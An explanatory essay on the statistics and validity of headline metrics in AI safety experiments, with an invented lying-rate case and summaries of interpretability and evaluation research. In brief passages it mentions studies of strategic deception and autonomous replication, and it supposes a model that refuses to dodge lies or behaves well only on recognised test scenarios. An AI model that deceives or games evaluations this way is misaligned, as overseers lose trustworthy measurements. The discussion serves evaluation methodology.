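# What a Headline Metric Must Satisfy Before It Can Support a Conclusion in an AI Safety Experiment

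## What a headline metric is, with one worked case

In an AI safety experiment, researchers test whether an AI system has some property that bears on safety, such as a readiness to deceive its users, or whether a change in training alters that property. They usually give the system a large set of prompts, score its responses, and condense the scores into one number. The headline metric is the number that the experiment's main conclusion rests on. It can be a rate, such as the percentage of answers in which a model lied. It can also be a multiple, a similarity score, or the share of some gap that a method closed.

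A share of a gap needs a formula, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, supplied the one that later alignment work has taken over. They studied whether a weak model can supervise a much stronger one, as a stand-in for humans who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They first fine-tuned a small language model (trained it further, on examples of a task) with correct labels and recorded its performance. The small model then labelled a fresh set of examples, mistakes included, and the team fine-tuned a large model on those labels. Last, they fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do the task at all. From the three performances they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

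$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the large model does no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On language tasks, they typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% after adding a training term that favours confident predictions.

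Nothing in the formula is peculiar to weak teachers. In general terms, the share of gap recovered is

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{lower reference}}{\text{upper reference} - \text{lower reference}}$$

where a reference point is any value against which researchers read a score: a floor, a ceiling, a baseline or a threshold. If the score counts errors, so that less is better, both differences change sign and the share stays the same. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper on weak-to-strong learning, has the formula in that form, with the teacher's error first above and below the line.

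### From answers to units

An experiment of this kind turns raw answers into units, computes a statistic from those units, and uses the statistic to support a claim about the system. An error at any step may not show in the final number.

A judge, which may be a person or another language model, first has to score the answers. It can miss a lie or raise a false alarm by flagging an honest answer. The tasks may be faulty too. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Caban treats the tasks, the simulated users and the judge as three layers whose losses multiply, so that losses of 30%, 20% and 25% would leave at most 42% of the valid signal. Caban concedes that this is a heuristic, and could not estimate the judge's loss for any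 of the five benchmark set-ups in the paper. The general point still seems right, since even a careful judge cannot repair a bad task.

Researchers must then group the scored answers by unit. A unit is whatever they sample independently and score, such as a scenario, a model or a human participant. Repeated answers from the same unit don't count as additional units. If a model answers one scenario 25 times, all 25 answers share that scenario's peculiarities, such as its wording, its subject and the temptation it presents. Counting them as 25 independent observations would make the result seem more precise than it is.

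### From units to a statistic

The statistic is the number that summarises the units, most often their average. How far can one trust it? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from the supposition that the questions in a test are a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that somebody might have written. Another draw would have given a somewhat different average. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble. For *n* independent questions with yes/no scores and an average score of *s*, it is

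$$SE = \sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$$

A score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so with 100 questions it runs from about 40% to 60%. If researchers repeated the experiment many times with fresh questions from the pool, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score on the whole pool.

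Putting each question to the model several times helps less than one might hope. The square of the standard error, the variance, has two parts. Questions differ from one another, and the model's answers to any one question vary as well. With *K* answers to each of *n* questions,

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

where *x* is the model's long-run average on a question and σ² is the variance of its answers to that question. A larger *K* shrinks only the second part. In Miller's worked example, with yes/no scores and questions that range evenly from hopeless to trivial, no amount of repetition cuts the variance by more than two thirds. The rest comes down only with more questions.

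Groups of related questions raise the same difficulty. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 when Miller treated the questions as independent, but 1.34, about three times as large, after accounting for shared passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same adjustment increased the standard error by only about 10%, so the effect of ignoring shared passages is hard to guess in advance.

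A standard error describes precision. To decide whether a result is more than noise, researchers also need the null distribution, which is the distribution of values the metric takes when there is no effect or relationship. *Experiments*, a set of Princeton lecture slides (Horta Ribeiro, 2026), gives the textbook case, in which researchers divide the difference between a treated and an untreated group by its standard error. If the treatment does nothing, the result follows a bell curve centred on 0 and falls more than 1.96 from 0 about 5% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result that far from 0 statistically significant. Other metrics can have null distributions with a different centre and shape, so researchers must work out the null distribution for the metric they use.

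Missing data can also make a statistic wrong. Horta Ribeiro imagines a test in which very hard mathematics questions time out. If the missing results are unrelated to both the treatment and the outcome, the experiment only loses some of its power to detect an effect. But if units with particular outcomes drop out more often than others, the missing data can bias the estimate, and a larger sample does not correct the bias.

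### From the statistic to a claim

The construct is the attribute that researchers want to measure, such as honesty or the refusal of harmful requests. They cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from a model's answers.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, break that inference into data, claim and warrant for HarmBench, a collection of prompts that try to draw harmful behaviour out of a language model. The data are the passes and failures on each prompt. The claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant, which connects the data to the claim, is the assumption that one tendency to refuse drives the responses to all the prompts. If several tendencies drive them, the score can still be computed, but it measures a blend. Stewart and colleagues rightly call the warrant the fragile part, because the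 score alone can't show whether the assumption holds.

An experiment on automated research shows how much a conclusion can depend on its warrant. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher, and took the PGR as their target. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days. That figure is valid for one pair of small models on one set of chat tasks. The copies' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks that they had not worked on, but only 0.47 on coding, and it brought no statistically significant improvement on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic suspects that the last result may be because this early trial was crude. Even so, the data fall far short of supporting 0.97 as a figure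 for weak supervision in general.

The same link is weak in other studies. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties that might contribute to a loss of human control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They considered whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered the property's full scope, and whether its results would carry over to real deployment. No study met their thresholds for a strong judgement that a property is present. They attributed this to limits of the evaluations, not to findings that the properties are absent.

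A metric can lack reliability or validity, two terms from the theory of testing. A test is reliable if it gives the same result when the thing being tested has not changed, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale that reads 70 kg whoever steps on it. The scale is perfectly reliable but not valid, because its reading doesn't depend on the person's weight. Similarly, five judges who agree on every answer may all be making the same mistake.

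*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in the attribute causes variation in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and a rise in it makes the liquid expand. Correlation is not enough. Among schoolchildren, shoe size goes up with reading ability because both go up with age, but measuring shoe size is not a valid test of reading. Under this definition, a lying rate is a valid measure of honesty only if honesty is something a model can have more or less of, and a change in honesty causes a change in the rate.

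On this account, validity is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on what anyone has found out about it. Caban's 42% would then have no literal meaning. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, contrasts Borsboom's conception, in which validity belongs to the instrument, with that of the psychologist Samuel Messick, in which it belongs to the inferences people draw from the scores. Truong and Koyejo adopt Borsboom's definition but, somewhat awkwardly, call validity a property of the inference a few pages later.

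The disagreement between Borsboom and Messick matters less for experimental design than it may seem. Borsboom's conditions suggest altering the model's honesty to see whether the score changes, then altering something else to see whether the score stays the same. Messick's view adds the caution that a score can support a narrow claim ("this model lied less often on these prompts") without supporting a broad one ("this model is more honest").

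### An invented case

The following experiment is invented. No laboratory ran it, and its numbers are made up to be easy to work with.

A team claims that a new training method reduces lying. The construct is honesty, meaning that a model reports what it believes. Burns and colleagues distinguish this from truthfulness, which means that a model reports what is true. A model that repeats a falsehood it believes is therefore mistaken but not lying.

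The team writes 40 scenarios and has three models answer each one 25 times, for 1,000 answers per model. The three are the original model, the treated model (the original after the new training), and, for comparison, a reference model trained on answers the team knows to be honest. A judge marks each answer as a lie or not. Four scenarios, labeled A to D here, account for most of the lies.

| | Original | Treated | Reference |
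|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in scenario A (25 answers) | 24 | 17 | 4 |
| Lies in scenario B (25 answers) | 24 | 17 | 4 |
| Lies in scenario C (25 answers) | 24 | 1 | 4 |
| Lies in scenario D (25 answers) | 24 | 1 | 4 |
| Lies in the other 36 scenarios (900 answers) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| All lies (1,000 answers) | 120 | 60 | 40 |
| Lying rate | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Answers declined | 0 | 80 | 0 |

In every model, the other 36 scenarios contain the same 24 lies, one in each of 24 scenarios and none in the remaining 12. The treated model declines to answer 80 times, and the other two never do. Its refusals are included in its 1,000 answers and counted as answers without a lie. The judge catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 3% of honest answers. The counts in the table are not corrected for either kind of error.

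The team takes the original model as its lower reference point and the reference model as its upper one. Because a lower lying rate is better, it uses the form of the formula that starts from the higher error:

$$\frac{12 - 6}{12 - 4} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75$$

The percentages of answers without a lie (88, 94 and 96) give the same result, (94 − 88)/(96 − 88) = 0.75. The headline is "75% of the gap closed". In the vocabulary above, the raw answers are each model's 1,000 responses, the units are the 40 scenarios, the statistic is 0.75, and the claim is that the method makes the model more honest.

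### The checks, in order

Seven checks determine whether the 75% figure can support that claim. The first four apply to any headline metric, and the last three apply only to particular kinds of number. The order matters because passing a later check does little for a metric that has failed an earlier one. For example, a narrow confidence interval doesn't help if the figure would have been the same whatever the truth was.

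1. The metric must be able to return the number that a rival hypothesis predicts. A rival hypothesis is another explanation of the result, under which the intended conclusion would be false. Researchers can try the metric on a negative control, a case where they know the effect to be absent, and on a positive control, where they have put in an effect of known size.
2. Scores must differ enough between units. Under saturation nearly all units sit at the top or the bottom of the scale, and the metric cannot tell them apart.
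3. The differences must arise for the intended reason, which is Borsboom's causal condition applied to the experiment at hand.
4. The reference points must be within reach. Some possible model should be able to score at the floor or at the ceiling, with these scenarios and this judge.
5. For a ratio or a share of a gap, the denominator needs a look of its own, since a small change in it can swing the result.
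6. An average, a cut-off or the best of many scores can conceal how the units behaved one by one.
7. Similarity scores and probes (small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations) work with thousands of dimensions, where a high value may turn up even when there is no relationship to find.

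## Can the metric return the number a rival explanation predicts?

The first check is to identify what else could produce the number. It has four steps, which researchers should complete before running the experiment, because it is hard to take a rival explanation seriously after seeing a good result.

1. Write down the claim.
2. Write down its strongest rivals, meaning the ones that a doubter who knew the set-up well would put forward.
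3. For the claim and for each rival, work out the value the headline metric would take if it were true.
4. If a rival predicts the same value as the claim, reject the metric and look for one on which the predictions differ.

The third step takes the most work. Testing whether a model "might just be refusing more" requires working out how many lies we should expect if that were true.

### The rival in the invented case

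In the invented case, the team claims that its training method makes a model more honest. The obvious rival explanation is that the treated model declines to answer more often but is no more honest, and still lies in 12% of its assertions (the answers where it states anything). The team's metric divides lies by all 1,000 answers, including refusals.

Suppose the treated model had declined 500 times. It would have made 500 assertions and told 60 lies. The team would see the same number of lies from a model that never declined but lied half as often.

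| Explanation | Declined | Lies | Lies per answer | Lies per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies half as often, never declines | 0 | 60 | 6% | 6% |
| Declines half the time, no more honest | 500 | 60 | 6% | 12% |

Both rows give the headline figure of 0.75. More scenarios wouldn't help, because both explanations would still predict the same figure. Lies per assertion distinguishes the two explanations.

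The model actually refused 80 times. If it is no more honest and refuses regardless of whether it would have lied, it should tell about 110 lies in its 920 assertions, for a headline of 0.12. The team counted 60 lies, so this rival explanation fails. Allowing for the refusals changes the result only a little, since the model lies in 6.5% of its assertions and the share of the gap on that measure is 0.68 instead of 0.75. Both conclusions require a count of the refusals.

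A stronger version of the rival explanation is that the model declines mainly where it would otherwise have lied. If 60 of the 80 refusals replaced lies and 20 replaced honest answers, 60 lies would remain, which is 6% of answers and 6.5% of assertions. Both figures match the observations, so the team needs a new experiment. It could ask the model the 80 declined questions again in a form that rules out refusal. The model should tell about 5 lies if it is as honest there as in its other assertions, and about 60 if it had been declining to avoid lying. The original model should get the reworded questions too, in case the rewording itself changes how much a model lies. Declining instead of lying may be an improvement, but the team claimed that the model reports what it believes, and it doesn't do that when it refuses.

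### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo developed the idea behind this check, which she calls severe testing. On her account, a claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well if the claim were false. Agreement is easy to get, and a team that looks only for agreement will find it in the 500-refusal case as readily as in any other.

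The second condition can be quantified by blanking out some of the original model's 1,000 answers at random, as if the model had declined. This can't change the model's honesty. With 500 answers blanked out, 60 of the 120 lies remain on average, so the headline metric reaches 0.75 or more about half the time. The test is then not severe, because a false claim would often pass it. With 80 blanked out, between about 105 and 116 lies remain in 95% of draws. A count of 60 would practically never occur, so the claim has passed a severe test against this rival explanation.

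The same 60 lies do not test the claim against the rival explanation that the model declines where it would have lied. How severe a test is always depends on the particular way the claim could be false. Statistical significance doesn't rule out this rival either. A small p-value (the probability of a result at least this large if there were no effect) counts against the hypothesis that nothing changed, but a model that has begun to decline half its questions has also changed a great deal, so the rival is compatible with a small p-value.

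### Negative and positive controls

Blanking out answers at random is a negative control. In general the procedure runs as follows.

1. Find or build a case that lacks the effect and resembles the real case in other respects.
2. Put it through the whole procedure, with the same judge, the same exclusions and the same formula.
3. Repeat this with fresh random draws, to obtain the null distribution.
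4. Compare the real result with that distribution, and not with zero.

The fourth step matters in the invented case because the headline metric averages 0.12 with 80 random refusals. A team that compared its result with zero would wrongly credit the method with closing about an eighth of the gap.

The third step need not take much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of interpretability (research into what goes on inside a network), notes that the smallest possible p-value with *B* random draws is 1/(*B* + 1), so twenty draws can give a p-value below 0.05. The paper also lists controls for neural networks that take little compute and each test something different, such as shuffling the labels, rotating the network's internal activations at random, or resetting one block of the network to random values.

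How closely the control resembles the real case can decide the result. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), a study of models that represent genes, counts the choice of control among its most consequential decisions. Its weakest control shuffles each feature independently across genes. This destroys all geometric structure, so a result can beat the control for many uninteresting reasons. A stricter control shuffles labels only among gene pairs that have similarly correlated activity and are similarly well connected. The strictest requires a result to beat the highest threshold set by any of the separate controls.

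*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tests whether labelled groups of features inside a model carry particular concepts by comparing them with random groups. The random groups match the labelled ones in number of features, spread over the model's layers and eligibility for selection, and differ only in their link to the concept. If a labelled group does better, its size or position can't be the reason.

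For a positive control, suppose a person finds the real lies in the original model's answers and rewrites half of them as honest answers. The judge catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 3% of honest answers, so the 120 answers it first flagged imply about 103 real lies. If it scored the whole set again after the rewriting, it would flag about 75. The metric therefore detects the effect but understates it, showing a 37.5% drop in the lying rate when the true drop is 50%.

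A positive control is most useful when an experiment finds no effect. Without one, readers can't tell whether the effect is absent or the metric couldn't have detected it.

### Measures that can return only one answer

Some measures fail the check by construction. Suppose the team had reported the average absolute change in the lying rate per scenario. The rival explanation "nothing changed" predicts 0, but the measure will almost never return 0, because absolute differences can't be negative and so can't cancel out. If a model lies half the time in every scenario, two runs of the same model, with 25 answers per scenario, will differ by about 11 percentage points on average, while the signed differences will average out to roughly 0. Squared distances have the same defect, and so do many similarity scores, for which researchers have to find the null distribution by shuffling the data.

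A procedure that searches for a pattern and reports the best one it finds is little better. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis of the time. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to match the photographs, because the team had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a language model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's internal activity correlated "significantly" with whether the review was favourable, although the model had learned nothing.

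Correcting for the number of tests removes that error. The paper rightly considers another kind of case harder, where a score is well above chance but no higher than a random network's, so comparing it with chance is misleading.

### Trained and random networks

The best-documented example involves sparse autoencoders. A transformer language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild those activations by combining a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these items latents and hope that each one stands for a concept a person can recognise.

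To score a latent, a language model first reads passages in which the latent is highly active and writes a description of it. A language model then gets passages with some tokens marked and must judge, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens are those on which the latent is active. A high score seems to mean that the autoencoder has found concepts the network learned in training. The rival explanation is that the score reflects simpler patterns already in the text or in the network's design. If so, latents from an untrained network should score about as high.

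Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia models, a public family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each network:

- the trained network;
- a network with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each of the trained weight matrices;
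- the same, except that the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers with which tokens enter and leave the network) stayed in place;
- the network as it stood before training began;
- as a control, the trained network with fresh random noise in place of every incoming token, so that a word never entered twice in the same form.

The last version, the control, should score at chance. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model it scored close to chance, while the scores of the trained network and the three random ones overlapped. A second way of scoring descriptions gave similar results. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also broadly closer between the trained and random networks than between either and the control. The random networks scored relatively low in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

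The comparison could not include "loss recovered", a popular measure that depends on how well the network still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activations. A random network predicts text badly with or without the replacement, so the measure is meaningless for such a network.

The noise control shows that the score can come out low, so the metric does respond to something, though possibly to little more than the identity of words. In one network that had never been trained, Heap and colleagues found a latent that was active on the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Such a latent is easy to describe, even though the network had learned nothing. The researchers suggest that text is already sparse, in that any given concept appears rarely, and that random networks preserve this sparsity. Consistent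 with this, an earlier study of chess, where useful concepts need not be rare, found that autoencoders were far better at extracting meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues also found a measure that separated trained from random networks. For each latent, they calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks but tended to stay low in random ones. The noise control also had a wide spread throughout, so spread alone would not have distinguished trained networks from that control. Only the trained networks had latents that were both active on many different tokens and well described by their explanations. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of substance in trained networks.

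*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, found a more encouraging result for metrics that rely on concepts labelled in advance. It compared autoencoders on a trained one-billion-parameter Pythia model with autoencoders on the same model before training. Sparse probing picks the latents whose activity best separates, say, biographies of nurses from other biographies, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can sort the texts from those latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has confused profession with gender, and tests whether switching off a few latents removes the confusion. The trained model scored much higher than the untrained one on both tests, but only slightly higher on automatic descriptions.

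The order was reversed on targeted probe perturbation, where the random network scored higher. This metric switches off the latents most relevant to one category and measures whether only that category's classifier gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues warn against treating the reversal as a fault in the metric, because they designed their tests to compare autoencoders on the same network. Classifiers that could use all the activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained network and 84% on the random one, so any metric that starts from classifier accuracy has a different baseline in each. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to spurious correlation removal, where the trained network scored higher, as hoped. Better evidence comes from within the random network, where the autoencoders did about as well as, or worse than, direct readings of the activations, so at least on these metrics,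 an autoencoder with nothing to find can get a poor score.

### Random dictionaries

We can test one rival explanation with a random network. Another is that the effect comes from the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will line up with almost any concept by luck, even if the autoencoder has learned nothing.

To test that, one has to keep the trained network and randomise the autoencoder, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did. An autoencoder's decoder gives each latent a direction in the space of activations, and its encoder determines when the latent is active. In one baseline they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder's directions could move during training, provided that each kept a cosine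 similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.)

The headline comparison looks very bad for fully trained autoencoders, because the baselines scored about as well. The baselines scored 0.87 against the trained autoencoders' 0.90 on automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The causal editing test measures whether changing a few latents can make a language model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

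The 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen baseline, though, and soft-frozen directions are not very random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any target at right angles to it. In the main model Korznikov and colleagues studied, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the soft-frozen latents had plenty of room to learn. When they froze the decoder completely, causal editing reached only 0.57 to 0.62. Explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces, was 0.85 for one fully trained design, 0.79 for its soft-frozen version and 0.58 with the decoder frozen. Both editing and reconstruction therefore get worse when the directions are actually random.

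On sparse probing, an autoencoder with completely random directions scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as a fully trained one. Yet sparse probing is one of the metrics that separated trained from random networks in *SAEBench*. A random network does badly because a latent can only pick up a concept that is present in the activations. When the concept is present, a large enough dictionary of random directions may contain one that picks it up. A good sparse-probing score is therefore some evidence about the network and much weaker evidence about the autoencoder.

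Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control on artificial data. They mixed 3,200 known features, about 20 at a time, into 100-dimensional activations and gave each autoencoder a dictionary of exactly the right size. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four autoencoder designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while the fourth recovered 43%. Explained variance therefore could not distinguish the fourth design from the others. In an easier version, with all features equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of them, so nearly full recovery was possible and the recovery measure could detect it. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occur independently of one another, but Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to make recovery harder.

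### What a passed control leaves open

The metrics so far have mostly failed a control or passed with reservations, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clean pass. A circuit is a small part of a model's internal wiring that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. In this study the behaviour was copying, in which the model sees a sequence of tokens, later sees the beginning of it again, and must supply the token that followed the first time. The team extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens that differed in how often they appeared in the training data, and compared each circuit with 100 random sets containing the same number of connections. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets, which gives each a p-value of about 0.01 by the formula above.

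This is less impressive than it sounds, because the team drew the random connections from anywhere in the model and did not require them to join up. A random set will therefore seldom contain the whole route that copying needs. Another result in the paper suggests that this matters a lot. A rival method ranks connections one at a time by estimated importance, which can leave them disconnected. At the same circuit size, it recovered only 2 to 15% of the accuracy of the larger models, while the team's preferred method recovered 79 to 99%. If connections chosen for their importance can do that badly, random ones are a weak control, and random sets that were also connected would have been a stricter one.

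Beating random connections also doesn't show that a circuit is the only one of its kind. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeatedly extracted circuits from the largest model, using tokens of similar frequency each time, two circuits shared on average less than 40% of their combined connections. Circuits for rare and common tokens differed slightly more. If that were because the model copies them by different mechanisms, connections found only for rare tokens should help mainly with rare tokens. But connections specific to one frequency band raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97% as much as on their own. All 75 circuits had beaten the random baseline, so passing it could not show whether the mechanisms differed.

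To check whether they had missed a real difference, the team built an artificial task in which a small model must copy after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six trained models, direct tests confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the team's procedure detected the difference. This makes the negative result on copying much more credible, although the test could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

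Many circuit studies use a lenient scoring rule that keeps every outgoing connection of any component the circuit touches, whether or not the discovery method selected that connection. This rule raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over one that keeps only the selected connections. A poor selection can then score almost as well as a good one, so the score can't return the low number predicted by the rival explanation that the selected connections are not enough.

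*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the correction of such false positives "a low bar". The deeper problem, it argues, is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well. All of them may then beat the same control. The paper separately warns that the measured quantity may not be what the claim is about. According to the paper, controls such as random networks should deal with much of that problem, but some of it remains. If a classifier can read a concept from a trained network's activations better than from a random network's, the concept is probably there because of training, but the network may not use it. Likewise, in the invented case, lies per assertion passes the control with random refusals, but a model that had merely learned to recognise the team's scenarios and behave well in them would pass it too.

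## Do the scores differ enough between units?

Even if a metric can return the number that a rival explanation predicts, it may still give nearly every unit the same score. For example, if every model in a comparison refuses every harmful prompt in a test, the scores are saturated at the top of the scale. Some of the models may give in much more easily under pressure, but the scores don't show this difference, so the test can't support a claim that one model is safer than another.

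Complete saturation is easy to spot, but more often the scores crowd together near one end of the scale, and the small differences that remain look like a ranking. Suppose one model refuses 97% of 400 harmful prompts and another refuses 98% of a different 400 from the same pool, a difference of four answers. The standard error of the difference is 1.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +3 points, which includes zero. Near the ceiling, faulty prompts and judge errors also account for a larger share of the recorded failures. For example, a judge that marks 3% of safe answers as unsafe would give a perfect model a score of 97%.

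Whether a test is saturated depends on which models are tested. Three of the four refusal datasets that Stewart and colleagues considered had mean pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94 across the models they looked at. The same prompts might still separate weaker models.

Saturation is a particular problem in tests for dangerous abilities. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the tests that AI companies use to judge whether a model could help amateurs make biological weapons. By June 2025, two of the three most common public tests were largely saturated. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such a test is good evidence that the model adds little risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of the work of making a weapon. Once every new model scores near the top, the test can't reduce that ambiguity.

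### Reliability

To put a number on the problem, researchers split the variance of the observed scores into two parts. One part comes from real differences between the units. The other is noise, which would come out differently if the same units took the test again. Reliability is the real part as a share of the total:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between units}}{\text{variance between units} + \text{noise variance}}$$

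At 1, a repeat of the test would give every unit the same score. At 0, the order of the units is pure chance.

Suppose a group of models fails to refuse harmful prompts 30% of the time on average, and their true failure rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each model gets its own random sample of 400 prompts. The variance between models is 5² = 25, the noise variance is about 5.2, and the reliability is 25/(25 + 5.2) = 0.83.

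Now suppose better training cuts every model's failure rate to a tenth of what it was. The average is now 3% and the standard deviation is 0.5 points, so the variance between models is 0.25. The noise variance is about 0.73, so the reliability is 0.25/0.98 = 0.26. The true order of the models hasn't changed and the test is as long as before, but about three quarters of the variance in the scores is now noise. Noise variance shrinks near the end of a scale, but here it fell by a factor of only about 7, while the variance between models fell by a factor of 100.

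### The reliability paradox

How much the units need to differ depends on the claim. Ranking models requires their scores to differ. It is easiest to show that a treatment works when all units respond to it in the same way. These two requirements can conflict.

In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) found this conflict in some of the best-established experiments in psychology. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, and they are slower when the word spells a different colour. A large project repeated the experiment in many laboratories and found the effect every time. Hedge and colleagues had students do seven tasks of this kind twice, three weeks apart, and calculated the reliability of each person's effect. For the Stroop slowdown, it was 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another. For the flanker task, in which people report the direction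 of an arrow among distracting arrows, it was 0.40 and 0.57. Another effect, the tendency to notice a large shape before the small shapes that compose it, was highly robust but had a reliability of 0.

This happens because variance between people is in the numerator of reliability, but it also adds to the standard error, which is the denominator in a test of whether the average effect differs from zero. If conflicting words slowed everybody by exactly 50 milliseconds, the experiment would be well suited to showing the effect but could not rank people by it.

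Subtracting one score from another makes this worse. In one group of students, response times on the flanker task had reliabilities of 0.74 without conflicting arrows and 0.66 with them, but the difference between the two had a reliability of only 0.40. The subtraction removes most of the variation in people's general speed but keeps the noise from both measurements. An AI experiment that scores each model by its change from a baseline does the same thing.

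Low reliability also weakens correlations. By a formula of the psychologist Charles Spearman,

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}$$

so with reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, a true correlation of 0.5 will show up as about 0.24. Researchers who find that lying rates barely correlate with some other trait across models may therefore have found only that one of their measures is noisy.

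The paradox doesn't always hold. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports redesigned decision-conflict tasks that measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials each. But a team can't assume that a test which shows a training effect in almost every model will also rank those models well.

### Answers are not units

The invented case has the opposite problem. Its scenarios differ enormously, and that makes the average imprecise.

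The original model lied in 12% of its 1,000 answers. If those answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.12 × 0.88/1000), or 1.0 percentage point. But the answers came from 40 scenarios, and the lying rate was 96% in four of them, 4% in 24 and 0% in 12. These 40 rates have a standard deviation of 28.4 points, so the standard error of their average is 28.4/√40, or 4.5 points.

The same correction applies to the improvement. The lying rate fell by 28 points in scenarios A and B, by 92 points in C and D, and not at all in the other 36. The average fall is 6 points, with a standard error of 3.3. With 40 scenarios, a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.02 instead of 1.96, which gives 6 ± 6.7 points. Treating the answers as independent would have given 6 ± 2.5.

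The wider interval includes zero, but whether to use it depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. If the team's claim is only about these 40 scenarios, the choice of scenarios adds no uncertainty. The only noise is then the variation in a model's answers to the same scenario, and the improvement is 6 ± 1.6.

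| How the team treats its data | Standard error of the 12% | Improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent answers | 1.0 | 6 ± 2.5 |
| 40 scenarios drawn from a larger pool | 4.5 | 6 ± 6.7 |
| These 40 scenarios and no others | 0.5 | 6 ± 1.6 |

The interval of ± 2.5 is too narrow for the larger pool and too wide for these 40 scenarios. The team needs the interval of ± 6.7 because its claim that the model is more honest extends beyond these 40 scenarios.

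*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark (a standard test) of cultural values in language models, gives the name that the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert used for pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate units: "sacrificial pseudoreplication". Survey statisticians measure the damage by the design effect,

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

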